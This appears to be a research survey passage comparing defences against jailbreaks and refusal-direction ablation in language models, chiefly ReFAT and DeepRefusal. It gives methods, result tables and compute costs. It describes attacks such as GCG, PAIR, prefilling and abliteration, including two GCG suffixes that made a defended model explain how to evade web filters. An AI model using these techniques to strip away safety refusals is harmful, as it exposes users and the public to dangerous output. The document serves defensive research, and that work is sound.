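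Subtraction and projection differ more over many layers than over one, because the residual stream carries every change forward. In the toy model, the average harmful prompt has a refusal feature of 4 and the average harmless prompt has 1. Subtracting 3 at one layer brings the harmful prompt down to 1. If later layers add nothing along this direction, subtracting 3 again gives −2, and a third subtraction gives −5. Projection doesn't build up like this, because the first removal leaves nothing to remove. Applying the formula literally at about 25 layers in a row would push harmful prompts far beyond anything a jailbreak does. Projection is therefore the more plausible reading, though only the original code could settle the question.

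Yu and colleagues say they left out the harmless average for speed, because computing it requires an extra step. The saving should be tiny. The method already computes the harmless mean ν to get the refusal direction, and the average of the projections equals the projection of the average, (r̂·ν)r̂, which takes one dot product per layer. Yu and colleagues also left the term out because it made little difference to performance in preliminary runs. This is a little surprising, since they found that zeroing the feature noticeably degraded an untrained model, but training may let the model adapt to activations that would otherwise disrupt it.

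It is also unclear which tokens the ablation affects. Yu and colleagues define H_x as the activations at the last token of the user's turn. Taken literally, this definition means that the training step changes the activations only at that token, not in the rest of the prompt or the reply. Arditi and colleagues, in contrast, removed the direction at every token.

These choices matter for reproducing the method. Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) implemented the step as projection when they adapted ReFAT to a smaller model in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*

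### What the model can learn from this

ReFAT regularly recalculates the refusal direction, which makes it difficult for the model to move its refusal signal to a new direction. The refusal direction is defined as the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations at its layer. If the model starts to mark harmful requests along a new direction, the two averages also move apart along that direction, and the next recalculation includes it. Apart from estimation error, the new mark therefore avoids removal for at most a few steps.

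Differences between harmful and harmless requests that cancel in the average would survive the ablation. Suppose the model places hacking requests at +2 on some coordinate, fraud requests at −2 and harmless requests at 0. If hacking and fraud are equally common, the harmful average is also 0, so the refusal direction does not include this coordinate. An MLP block can still learn to refuse at both +2 and −2. If the ablation affects only the last token of the user's turn, the model can also use attention to pick up signs of harm from the other tokens of the prompt. Either way, refusal should depend on more than one simple signal, which is the defence's aim.

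ReFAT ablates the refusal feature only on harmful requests, so the model could also learn to detect the ablation instead of the harm. Projection sets the feature to zero, while harmless prompts in Llama-3 8B lie well away from zero. Refusing whenever the value is near zero would lower the training loss without making the model any better at recognising harm. Resetting the feature to the harmless average would make this shortcut harder to learn, because that value is normal for harmless prompts. Ablating some of the harmless requests as well would remove the shortcut, but Yu and colleagues did not try this.

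ReFAT made GCG and PAIR much less successful, which suggests that the shortcut is not mainly what the models learned. Both attacks change only the prompt, so a model that had just learned to detect ablated activations should be no better at resisting them.

### Data, settings and tests

Yu and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 harmful requests from a dataset that Zou and colleagues assembled for an earlier defence, and on 5,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues. To teach the model not to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, they added 150 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of such requests, with answers written by Llama-3 8B.

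They updated the models with LoRA, which trains small low-rank matrices added to the original weights instead of changing all the weights directly.

| Setting | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with ablation | 8 to 32 | 8 to 32 | 7 to 28 |
| Probability of ablation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| LoRA rank | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
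| Passes over the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They chose the ablation settings by trying four probabilities, from 0.25 to 1, and four ranges of layers. A probability of 0.5 gave the best balance between safety on plain requests and on attacked ones. Ablating the last half or the last three quarters of the layers gave the most stable training. Training for more than one pass over the data led to overfitting and higher attack success rates.

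They tested on 400 harmful requests, 200 each from HarmBench and AdvBench. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and the hand-written templates with HarmBench's default settings, except that PAIR's attacker was the open model Mixtral 8x7B instead of GPT-4. The fifth attack was ablation, with the refusal feature set to its average on harmless requests. They judged the responses with HarmBench's classifier, a small version of StrongReject and Meta's Llama Guard 2.

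The paper compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data, LAT, and two kinds of input-space adversarial training. Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) trains on attack prompts found with GCG, and continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the prompt's embeddings.

The comparison is slightly uneven. Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT on 40 AdvBench requests but ran R2D2 and CAT with their published default settings. They report that small changes to these defaults often made the two methods much worse, so more tuning might not have helped. The LAT result comes from a Llama-3 8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had already released, so it differs from the others in training data as well as method. The comparison has no LAT results for Mistral or Gemma, and no R2D2 result for Gemma, where R2D2 training was unstable and ran into memory problems.

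### Results on Llama-3 8B

The table shows the percentage of requests that led to harmful answers (lower is better). The figures come from the conference version of Yu and colleagues' paper.

| Llama-3 8B | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Templates | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 |
| Refusal training | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 |
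| R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 |
| CAT | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 |
| LAT | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 |

The largest gain is against ablation, whose success rate fell from 53.3% to 10.4%. No other method got it below 36.5%. ReFAT trains against this attack, so some advantage is unsurprising, but the test differs from the training step. The attack resets the feature, whereas training removes it, and the attack takes its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that was not part of the training data. The attacker presumably also recomputes the direction on the defended model, although Yu and colleagues don't say so explicitly. They did not test an attacker who removes several directions at once.

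PAIR is a fairer test because it only rewrites the request. ReFAT reduced PAIR's success rate from 29.9% to 11.5%, the best result of any method. LAT and CAT did better than ReFAT against GCG, with attack success rates of 9.06% and 11.8%, compared with 13.3% for ReFAT.

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues give no error bars, but with 400 requests and success rates around 10%, the difference between two methods has a standard error of roughly two points. CAT's lead over ReFAT on GCG is smaller than that, and LAT's is about twice as large. ReFAT's 9.2-point lead over LAT on PAIR is much harder to explain by chance. This rough calculation treats the requests for each method as separate samples and ignores differences between training runs, which could be large.

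AutoDAN and the templates are weak tests of any defence on this model because they rarely succeeded against the original Llama. Their success rates were 2.07% and 7.13%, lower than the 10.4% for requests with no attack, though the figures are not fully comparable because the no-attack rate covers only HarmBench requests.

With no attack, the ReFAT model gave harmful answers to 7.60% of requests, the highest rate among the trained models, compared with 4.91% after ordinary refusal training and 3.25% with LAT. One possible reason is that it was trained on only half as many harmful requests in their normal form. But the gap between ReFAT and refusal training is about 5 requests out of 200, and it did not appear on the other two models.

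### Results on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B

Mistral and Gemma were much easier to attack than Llama at the start, so their results show more of what the training does.

| Model | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Templates | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| R2D2 | 5.59 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
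| CAT | 9.71 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
| ReFAT | 5.79 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B, original | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| Refusal training | 5.10 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.90 | 44.2 |
| CAT | 4.35 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 64.4 |
| ReFAT | 5.17 | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 |

Comparing ReFAT with refusal training isolates the effect of ablation, since both use the same data. Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement against the hand-written templates. It cut their success rate on Mistral from 72.9% to 15.3%, and on Gemma it ended at 9.90%, the same as ReFAT. Against GCG, however, most of the improvement came from ablation. Refusal training lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma only from 61.4% to 54.7%, while ReFAT lowered it to 11.6%, and the pattern on Mistral was similar. The templates are fixed, but GCG searches for a weakness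 in the particular model it attacks, and ablation seems to remove a weakness that this search would otherwise find.

This partly answers the worry that GCG and PAIR would adapt to the defended model and find another way to get past its refusals. They still succeeded between 8.75% and 21.8% of the time across the three models, but far less often than before. The tests used HarmBench's default search effort, and a longer search might succeed more often.

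Protection carries over better from attacks inside the model to attacks on the prompt than the other way round. CAT, which trains against perturbed embeddings, did well against GCG, but on Gemma the ablation attack still succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 44.2% after plain refusal training. ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction inside the model during training, also protected against changes to the prompt.

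An attacker can also choose whichever attack works best. Among the four attacks that only change the prompt, the best one succeeded against ReFAT 13.3% of the time on Llama, 28.5% on Mistral and 11.6% on Gemma. The lowest rates for any other defense were 16.1%, 39.5% and 14.9%, so ReFAT did best on all three models, but its lead was large only on Mistral. None of the tests included prefilling.

Later independent results were less favourable. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined safety and usefulness into one score and found that, on average across eight models, ReFAT scored lower than no defence.

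### Answers under ablation

Yu and colleagues also looked at how Llama-3 8B answers under the ablation attack. The original model tends to open playfully and then give the user what they asked for. When asked how to steal someone's identity, it began with "A sneaky question!" and then listed steps.

The ReFAT model also opens playfully with a remark about "The old 'don't do this' alert!", but then declines. In another case it refuses to give an algorithm for cracking passwords and explains why at some length. Without the attack, both models refuse such requests in a standard, rather flat way.

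So the ablation still changes the wording of the defended model's responses, but it no longer determines whether the model complies. ReFAT seems to have weakened the link between a friendly opening and a harmful answer. This might also help against prefilling, but a handful of examples isn't enough evidence to tell.

### General ability and over-refusal

Any defence can lower attack success by making the model less useful, so Yu and colleagues measured usefulness with MMLU, MT-Bench and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered. For MT-Bench, they replaced the usual GPT-4 judge with Prometheus, an open model trained to grade answers.

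| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, original | 7.24 | 65.9 | 97.2% |
| Refusal training | 6.85 | 65.0 | 96.4% |
| ReFAT | 6.98 | 65.2 | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 7.02 | 58.9 | 92.4% |
| Refusal training | 6.70 | 58.2 | 88.4% |
| ReFAT | 6.94 | 58.2 | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 6.60 | 52.0 | 89.2% |
| Refusal training | 6.46 | 52.4 | 88.4% |
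| ReFAT | 6.53 | 52.4 | 88.7% |

ReFAT did at least as well as refusal training on every measure, so the small losses compared with the original models seem to come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the ablation. The largest loss was in Mistral, which answered 4 fewer of every 100 XSTest prompts after either kind of training.

The other methods mostly reduced helpfulness or general ability more than ReFAT did. R2D2 reduced the share of XSTest prompts answered to 90.2% on Llama and 80.0% on Mistral. CAT was close to ReFAT on Llama but fell to 83.6% on Mistral. With LAT, Llama answered 98.0% of the prompts but had the lowest MMLU and MT-Bench scores of any method, at 63.8 and 6.54.

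As a second check, Yu and colleagues counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions, none of which a model should refuse. With ReFAT, Llama refused 0 questions, Mistral 2 and Gemma 6. With CAT, they refused 0, 11 and 15. With R2D2, Llama refused 14 and Mistral 10. These numbers are reassuring, but the test is easy because few exam questions sound dangerous.

XSTest is the harder test, but Yu and colleagues trained the models on 150 of its 250 harmless prompts and tested them on the other 100, which are very similar. This doesn't bias the comparison with baselines trained on the same data, but the absolute scores may be too optimistic for harmless requests of other kinds.

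The choice of judges also adds some doubt. Yu and colleagues used the same three judges to decide whether a model had answered an XSTest prompt. One of them, Llama Guard 2, classifies content as safe or unsafe, and a polite refusal and a helpful answer to a harmless question are both safe. Yu and colleagues do not explain how they turned such verdicts into a compliance rate.

When Merchan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 1B with their adaptation of ReFAT, its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 7.8% to 23.8%. This result does not contradict the original figures, because their model was much smaller, they updated all of its weights, and their training set came from a different source. But it suggests that the low over-refusal in the original experiments may depend on the model and on the choice of harmless examples.

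### Failures in other languages and registers

Some GCG prompts still jailbroke the defended Llama, and Yu and colleagues describe two of them. In one, the search produced a suffix containing the word "italiano", and the model apologised in Italian for any offence, then supplied code for getting around a website's security filters. In the other, the suffix asked for plain, everyday speech, and the model addressed the user as "bro" and explained in slang how to exploit a flaw in a web server.

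Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to the prompts used to compute the refusal direction. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and looked very different from prompts in Italian or slang. A direction computed from one style of text may miss how the model represents harm in another. Training with that direction removed would then not protect the model against harmful prompts in the other style. They suggest computing the direction from prompts with more varied languages and styles.

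The explanation is plausible but doesn't quite match the method they describe. They used Alpaca to study jailbreaks, while the training algorithm takes its harmless prompts from the training data, which are mostly UltraChat conversations. The argument still holds if those conversations also contain little Italian or slang.

The refusal examples could equally be at fault. If nearly all the harmful requests and refusals in training are in standard English, the model gets little training in refusing in any other style, whatever direction the algorithm removes. Fixing the examples would require varied refusals to train on. If the problem is the direction, varied prompts are needed only to compute it, which takes little work because those prompts need no answers. Training one model with each change would show which matters more.

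Two examples also can't show how common such failures are. GCG still succeeded on 13.3% of requests against this model, and Yu and colleagues do not report how many of those successes involved a change of language or register. Better training data might prevent many of these attacks if most involved such a change, but if few did, GCG is mainly exploiting something else.

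## The cost of a simulated attack compared with a searched one

The case for ReFAT is based on its lower compute use as well as its robustness. Yu and colleagues report that it needs about 1,700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 and 10 times fewer than CAT or LAT. The saving over R2D2 is very large by any measure, but the saving over CAT and LAT is usually less than tenfold and may be quite small when measured in hours.

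### How the other methods find their attacks

R2D2 searches for suffixes with GCG. Each GCG step uses a gradient to pick promising token changes, runs the model on 512 candidate suffixes, and keeps the best. A full search takes hundreds of steps. Mazeika and colleagues, who designed R2D2, reported that one attack on a 7B model took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Running a new search for every training example would be too slow, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. Each training step draws 8 of them, improves each with 5 more GCG steps against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

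In CAT, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, 2024) perturb the prompt's embeddings instead of trying tokens one by one. Embeddings can move slightly in any direction, so they compute how each one should change to make a chosen harmful answer more likely, take a small step that way, and repeat this 10 times, keeping the total change within a size limit. They then train the model to refuse despite the perturbation. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real text, so nobody could type the attack.

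LAT runs the same kind of search deeper in the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) perturbs the residual stream only at the prompt's tokens, at four layers at once, with a separate size limit for each layer. The search makes a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely, and the model is then trained to do the opposite.

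All three searches need backward passes. A forward pass runs the model from input to output, while a backward pass works back from a loss to compute how each quantity affected it. A search uses this information to decide how to change the attack. ReFAT doesn't need a backward pass to simulate the attack, because a forward pass produces the activations it averages. It has no target answer or loss to differentiate at this stage, so it can also discard intermediate values that a backward pass would need.

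### Where the pass counts come from

Yu and colleagues give these counts for one attacked training example:

| Method | What the attack changes | How training finds it | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nothing | No attack | 1 | 1 |
| R2D2 | Tokens | 5 GCG steps | 2,566 | 6 |
| CAT | Embeddings | 10 gradient steps | 11 | 11 |
| LAT | Residual stream | 10 gradient steps | 11 | 11 |
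| ReFAT | Residual stream | Difference in means | 1.5 | 1 |

Every row includes one forward and one backward pass for the training update, and the remaining passes are for the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues count 513 forward passes and one backward pass per GCG step, so five steps take 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes.

ReFAT's extra half pass per training example comes from running 64 prompts every four steps to recompute the refusal directions. At a batch size of 32, the model trains on 128 examples in those four steps, and 64/128 = 0.5. This slightly overstates the extra compute, since the extra passes cover only prompts, while training examples also include replies.

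The figure of 1.5 forward passes doesn't hold for Gemma 7B, although the paper's table lists it for that model too. Gemma's batch size was 8, so four steps cover only 32 examples, and the 64 prompts add two forward passes per example. ReFAT then needs 3 forward passes and 1 backward pass per example, and CAT needs only 5.5 times as many passes in total. Reusing the current batch, as the pseudocode does, would add a quarter of a forward pass per example at any batch size.

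### Checking the 1,700-fold and tenfold savings

| Way of counting | R2D2 relative to ReFAT | CAT or LAT relative to ReFAT |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes only | 1,711 | 7.3 |
| All passes equally | 1,029 | 8.8 |
| A backward pass as two forward passes | 737 | 9.4 |

Yu and colleagues say their ratios cover forward and backward passes together, but 1,700 is the ratio of forward passes alone. Their factor of 10 is more accurate.

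Counting a backward pass as two forward passes is common for full training, where the backward pass computes gradients for both activations and weights. LoRA freezes the original weights, and an attack search needs no weight gradients at all, so counting a backward pass as one forward pass is probably the best of the three methods for these experiments. It gives savings of about 1,030 and 8.8 times.

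These ratios apply only to attacked examples. None of the methods attacks harmless examples, which take one forward and one backward pass. If half the examples are harmless, CAT averages 12 passes per example, 4.8 times ReFAT's 2.5, and R2D2's ratio falls to about 515. CAT's default mix has seven harmless examples for every harmful one, which would lower its average to 1.8 times ReFAT's 2.5. Yu and colleagues trained CAT on the same data as ReFAT but with CAT's default settings, so it isn't clear which mix applied.

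The count for LAT also depends on how many weight updates share a perturbation. Yu and colleagues tested a LAT model that others had trained, so they didn't measure the compute used to train it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version of LAT with 16 search steps and four weight updates per round. If all four updates use the same perturbation, each accounts for four search steps, or 5 forward and 5 backward passes with the update included, which is four times ReFAT's compute.

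Published comparisons between the searched attacks vary just as much. Xhonneux and colleagues report that a complete R2D2 run takes 299 times as much computation as their method, but their totals give that ratio only for CAPO, a variant of CAT based on preference training. For CAT itself, the ratio is about 708 (165.6 million passes against 234,000). They also assume 2,000 R2D2 steps with 32 attacked prompts each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps with 8. With the smaller numbers, the ratio for CAT would be roughly 45.

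### Hours, money and memory

Pass counts don't measure how much of the work can run in parallel. GCG's 512 candidates are independent, so a GPU can process many of them at once, while the gradient steps in CAT and LAT have to run one after another. This may be why Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a larger gap in time. On one A100, a single update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT. R2D2's batch was four times as large, so it took about 120 times as long per example, close to the 128-fold difference in attack passes. Timings evidently depend a lot on the implementation, so a ratio from one set-up may not carry over to another.

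*MixAT* (2025) gives the most useful set of training costs. Its method, also called MixAT, paraphrases harmful requests and then applies CAT's gradient search to them. A simpler version, PAP-AT, trains on the paraphrases without the search. The table shows costs for Zephyr 7B. The R2D2 time comes from Mazeika and colleagues.

| Method | GPUs | Training time | Memory | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
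| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | Not reported | $192.0 |
| CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | 47 GB | $20.0 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | 72 GB | $8.3 |
| PAP-AT | 2 A100 | 2 h 50 min | 43 GB | $8.9 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 4 h | 47 GB | $11.2 |

In dollars, R2D2 costs about 10 times as much as CAT and 23 times as much as LAT. CAT costs more than twice as much as LAT, although both have the same number of passes per example in Yu and colleagues' table. CAT ran for 760 steps and LAT for 100, and the H200 is also a newer GPU.

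The comparison between PAP-AT and MixAT comes closest to isolating how much time and memory a gradient search adds, because both ran for 300 steps on the same hardware. The search lengthened training by 41% on Zephyr and by 32% on Llama-3 8B, from 3 h 40 min to 4 h 50 min. It raised memory use by about a tenth on both models. Leaving out the search would therefore save roughly a quarter of the training time, far less than the 90% that a tenfold saving implies. A likely reason is that *MixAT* follows CAT's default settings, in which most examples are harmless and need no attack.

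ReFAT might save more than this, since its training data contain a larger share of harmful requests. But Yu and colleagues report no training times, and independent figures are hard to get. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. ReFAT should use about as much memory as ordinary refusal training, since it still needs a backward pass for every update.

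### Cheaper searches since 2024

Token search has become faster but still takes a lot of compute. *SecPO* (2026), which deals with instructions hidden in material that a model reads, puts the fastest gradient-based token attacks at about one GPU-minute per sample, a twentieth of the time Mazeika and colleagues reported for GCG. At that rate, attacking each of ReFAT's 5,000 harmful requests once would take about 83 GPU-hours, and the attacks would become outdated as the model changed.

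Two papers from 2026 propose different ways to reduce LAT's computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues search for the perturbation on a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP neurons removed, then apply it to the full model. Combined with a method that trains far fewer parameters, this cut the computation per step by 29.6% on average but moderately reduced robustness. They worked on classifiers, so the result may not carry over to chat models. They also estimate that an eight-step search takes about two-thirds of LAT's computation. By that estimate, removing the search would reduce LAT's computation by at most a factor of three.

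*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports robustness comparable to LAT's with 1,000 times fewer samples, by training on abstract personality traits instead of specific harmful behaviours. Using fewer samples shortens training, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to search for each perturbation.

The biggest challenge to ReFAT's compute advantage is the older, simpler idea of taking one gradient step instead of ten. By Yu and colleagues' way of counting, a one-step attack needs 2 forward and 2 backward passes, only 1.6 times ReFAT's total. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this with CAPO on Gemma 2B. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points with one step and by 52.5 points with ten, a difference of four requests in a test of only 40. General ability suffered slightly more with one step, as the MMLU score fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. These results are preliminary because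 they come from one small model and one attack.

A defense against abliteration alone can now take less compute than either kind of training. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) edits a finished model in about two minutes on one A100, using 256 prompts. Brugere and colleagues explain that the edit adds a strong decoy signal, so an attacker removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place.

ReFAT needs hundreds of times fewer passes than R2D2, but gradient-based attacks need only from less than two to about nine times as many passes as ReFAT. The dollar costs are also small for models of this size. In *MixAT*, CAT and LAT runs on 7B and 8B models cost about $7 to $32.

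### Trading adaptation for speed

An attack that needs less compute lets a developer run more experiments, such as the trial runs that Yu and colleagues used to choose ReFAT's settings. The saving also grows with model size. *MixAT* found that costs rose roughly in line with model size, and training a 32B model with CAT took 11 h 20 min on two H200s and cost about $113. Developers who train much larger models, or who repeat safety training for every release, have more reason to care about a fivefold difference.

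ReFAT gives up the search for whatever currently breaks the model. Its attack follows the refusal directions as they change, but within a batch it removes the same average difference per layer from every harmful request. LAT can find a different perturbation for each request, including along directions where the harmful and harmless averages are equal. If ReFAT leaves the model with a weakness along such a direction, its training will not expose it. Brugere and colleagues add that an attacker can estimate a new refusal direction from other prompts, another layer or another token position.

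*MixAT* provides some evidence that training works better when the attacks are updated during training. Its main measure is the share of requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeds. On Llama-3 8B, this share was 52.5% when training used attacks generated once against the original model, and 25% when it generated new ones as the model changed. Adding GCG attacks to a tenth of the samples lowered the share to 15%, but made training almost eight times as expensive. With 40 test requests, these figures correspond to 21, 10 and 6 successes. Updating the attacks clearly helped, but the benefit of adding GCG is less certain.

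ReFAT's regular updates should avoid some of the weakness of attacks fixed in advance, although *MixAT* didn't test attacks based on the refusal direction. Training against a compute-heavy search can also give narrow protection. Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 helped less against PAIR and other attacks unlike the GCG suffixes it trained on. A single gradient step takes little more compute than ablation, so a developer could combine the two by removing the refusal feature and then taking one step towards any remaining weakness, though Yu and colleagues did not try this.

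## DeepRefusal: random ablation across layers and tokens

ReFAT ablates the refusal direction for either every harmful request in a batch or none of them. DeepRefusal, introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment* in September 2025, instead removes it at random layers and tokens. It also trains the model to refuse after it appears to have begun a harmful answer, which ReFAT's training does not cover. Yuanbo Xie and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the method and published it in the Findings of EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. They report that it lowers attack success rates by about 95% across four models, but that average includes two large failures, and the defended models also refuse many harmless requests.

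### One direction, chosen in advance

Before training, Xie and colleagues pick a single direction using Arditi and colleagues' procedure, which tests whether adding a candidate direction makes the model refuse and whether projecting it out makes the model comply. They use the same direction at every layer throughout training.

ReFAT uses a separate direction for each layer and keeps updating these directions, without checking whether each one controls refusal. Xie and colleagues also tried updating their direction, but the updates were unstable and they struggled to find a direction that passed both tests at every point in training. A fixed direction also saves compute, since training needs no extra passes to re-estimate it. However, the model's refusal signal could move to a new direction that training never removes.

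### Removing it at random

At each layer l, a random draw Q_l equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For each token t at that layer, a second draw M_{l,t} also equals 1 with probability p. DeepRefusal removes the refusal feature from an activation h only where both draws are 1:

h′ = h − Q_l · M_{l,t} · (r̂·h)r̂

DeepRefusal uses plain projection, whereas it is unclear whether ReFAT subtracts or projects. The layer and token draws are independent, so the chance of removal at any one layer and token is p². Xie and colleagues settled on p = 0.5, which makes that chance one in four.

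DeepRefusal makes separate random draws for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each layer. Ablating a block's output only stops that block from adding to the refusal signal, while ablating the residual stream removes the refusal signal that all earlier layers have added.

Suppose four layers each add 1 to the refusal feature of a harmful prompt, so it ends at 4. If training erases the feature after the second layer, the last two layers bring it back up to 2. Xie and colleagues describe this as forcing the model to rebuild its refusal mechanism. But an attacker who removes the refusal direction at every layer keeps the feature at 0, so the model can resist only by basing its refusal on something else. Random removal encourages the model both to rebuild the feature and to rely on something else, and only experiments can show which solution a model learns.

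DeepRefusal ablates the refusal feature on harmless training examples as well as harmful ones. The model therefore can't lower its loss by using the feature's absence as a sign of harm, a shortcut that ReFAT allows.

### Refusing after a harmful opening

The second ingredient addresses a weakness in safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The probability of a harmful reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can bring it close to zero by making only the first token very unlikely. The model might still readily complete a harmful reply once it has begun. Prefilling supplies the first few tokens and so bypasses most of what safety training changed.

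Qi and colleagues showed how much a reply's opening matters by starting replies from the base version of Llama-2 7B, which has had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

Their remedy is to train on "safety recovery examples", which each contain a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In half the cases k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 7B on 256 such examples together with ordinary instructions. This reduced the success rate of prefilling with 40 harmful tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%, and that of GCG on AdvBench requests from 65.6% to 19.0%.

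DeepRefusal uses harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work which found that refusals typically start within the first 20 tokens, so these openings end just after the point where a model would normally have refused. The narrow range could teach the model to switch to a refusal at roughly that length. The main results give only one prefilling rate per model, so it is unclear how well the defence works against much shorter or longer openings. Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal also requires harmful answers to train on.

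### The loss and the training run

Let x be a harmful request, y_c a harmful answer to it and y_r a refusal. Let u be a harmless request with a helpful answer v, and let H′ stand for the randomly ablated activations. The loss is

L = −α · average of log P(y_r | x, first k tokens of y_c; H′) − (1 − α) · average of log P(v | u; H′)

with α = 0.2, as in Qi and colleagues' work. The first term trains the model to refuse while it faces two simulated attacks at once, a prefilled opening and a missing refusal direction. The second keeps it helpful under the same ablation. Neither term includes plain refusals with no harmful opening, although Xie and colleagues list them among the training data and their pseudocode samples them. The formula is probably incomplete, not the training.

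The training data consist of 2,000 harmful requests from the collection that ReFAT also used, 4,000 harmless UltraChat conversations, and 500 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench, another benchmark for over-refusal. Xie and colleagues trained rank-16 LoRA matrices for one pass over the data, or about 400 updates at a batch size of 16. This took around 45 minutes on one A100.

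### Results on four models

Xie and colleagues tested the models on 500 harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, but used fewer for GCG. For direction removal, they tested both the direction computed from the model before the defence ("old direction" in the table) and one computed afresh on the model under attack ("new direction"). Refusal training and refusal training with harmful openings use the same data as DeepRefusal. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

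| Model | No attack | Templates | CodeAttack | GCG | Old direction | New direction | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3 8B | 2.4 | 7.0 | 87.1 | 24.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 86.8 |
| Refusal training | 0.2 | 3.0 | 58.8 | 62.0 | 70.8 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| With harmful openings | 0.6 | 4.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
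| Original Llama-2 7B | 0.2 | 7.6 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 42.0 | 20.7 | 73.3 | 64.5 |
| With harmful openings | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 20.0 | 16.3 | 80.6 | 0.2 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Original Mistral 7B | 36.7 | 82.8 | 86.5 | 82.0 | 94.8 | – | 95.8 |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 17.7 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 35.3 | – | 91.0 |
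| With harmful openings | 0.0 | 10.1 | 92.5 | 40.0 | 4.0 | – | 0.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 1.5 | 73.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |
| Original Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 10.6 | 89.6 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 17.5 |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 3.5 | 73.9 | 40.0 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 10.0 |
| With harmful openings | 0.0 | 2.5 | 73.9 | 2.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 0.2 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against DeepRefusal on Llama-3 or Gemma. Averaged over the attacks in the table, success rates fell by more than 99% on these two models, but only by about 86% on Llama-2 and 81% on Mistral.

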